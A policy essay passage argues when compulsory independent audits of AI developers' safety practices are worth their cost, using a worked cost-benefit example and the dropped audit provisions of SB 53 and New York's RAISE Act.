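There is strong evidence that AI companies' safety practices are hidden from outsiders. Most companies in the transparency index published no risk tests at release, Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI, and Brundage and colleagues found that even the best outside assessments don't involve independent auditors who have extensive non-public information. But this evidence doesn't show that the hidden practices are bad, or that customers would pay for proof of better ones.

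Customers may not need audits to be compulsory. Ball expects few large corporations to use models from uncertified developers once certificates exist, and if he is right, developers will pay for audits to keep those customers. People outside the market have no such influence, and neither does a government trying to protect them, because a developer earns little by informing either. The existing evidence therefore supports compulsory audits of risks to outsiders more strongly than compulsory audits for customers' benefit.

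A mandate also has to be worth its cost. If a year's delay costs $1 billion in the example, a conclusive audit raises the value of the government's best choice from $0.5 billion to $1 billion. Moderately thorough audits of five developers would cost at least $5 million. Even if staff time and record-keeping brought the total to $50 million, the $0.5 billion gain would be ten times the cost. But if the audits were right only 70% of the time, waiting for them would be worth $0.4 billion, so the government would do better to act at once and the audits would not improve its decision.

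The mandate therefore passes the test only if auditors don't depend on the developer's goodwill and can see the records that reveal causes. Early drafts of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required audits but, according to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, didn't settle who would perform them or how the auditors would stay financially independent. Legislators removed the audit sections, and Ball thinks that was probably for the better. A new mandate should settle both questions, cover only the largest developers, and expire after a few years unless the audits have proved useful.

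The duty to keep records can take effect before the audit evidence is complete. It costs little and requires no auditors. Without it, a developer could delete a budget request in 2026 that an auditor would need in 2028.
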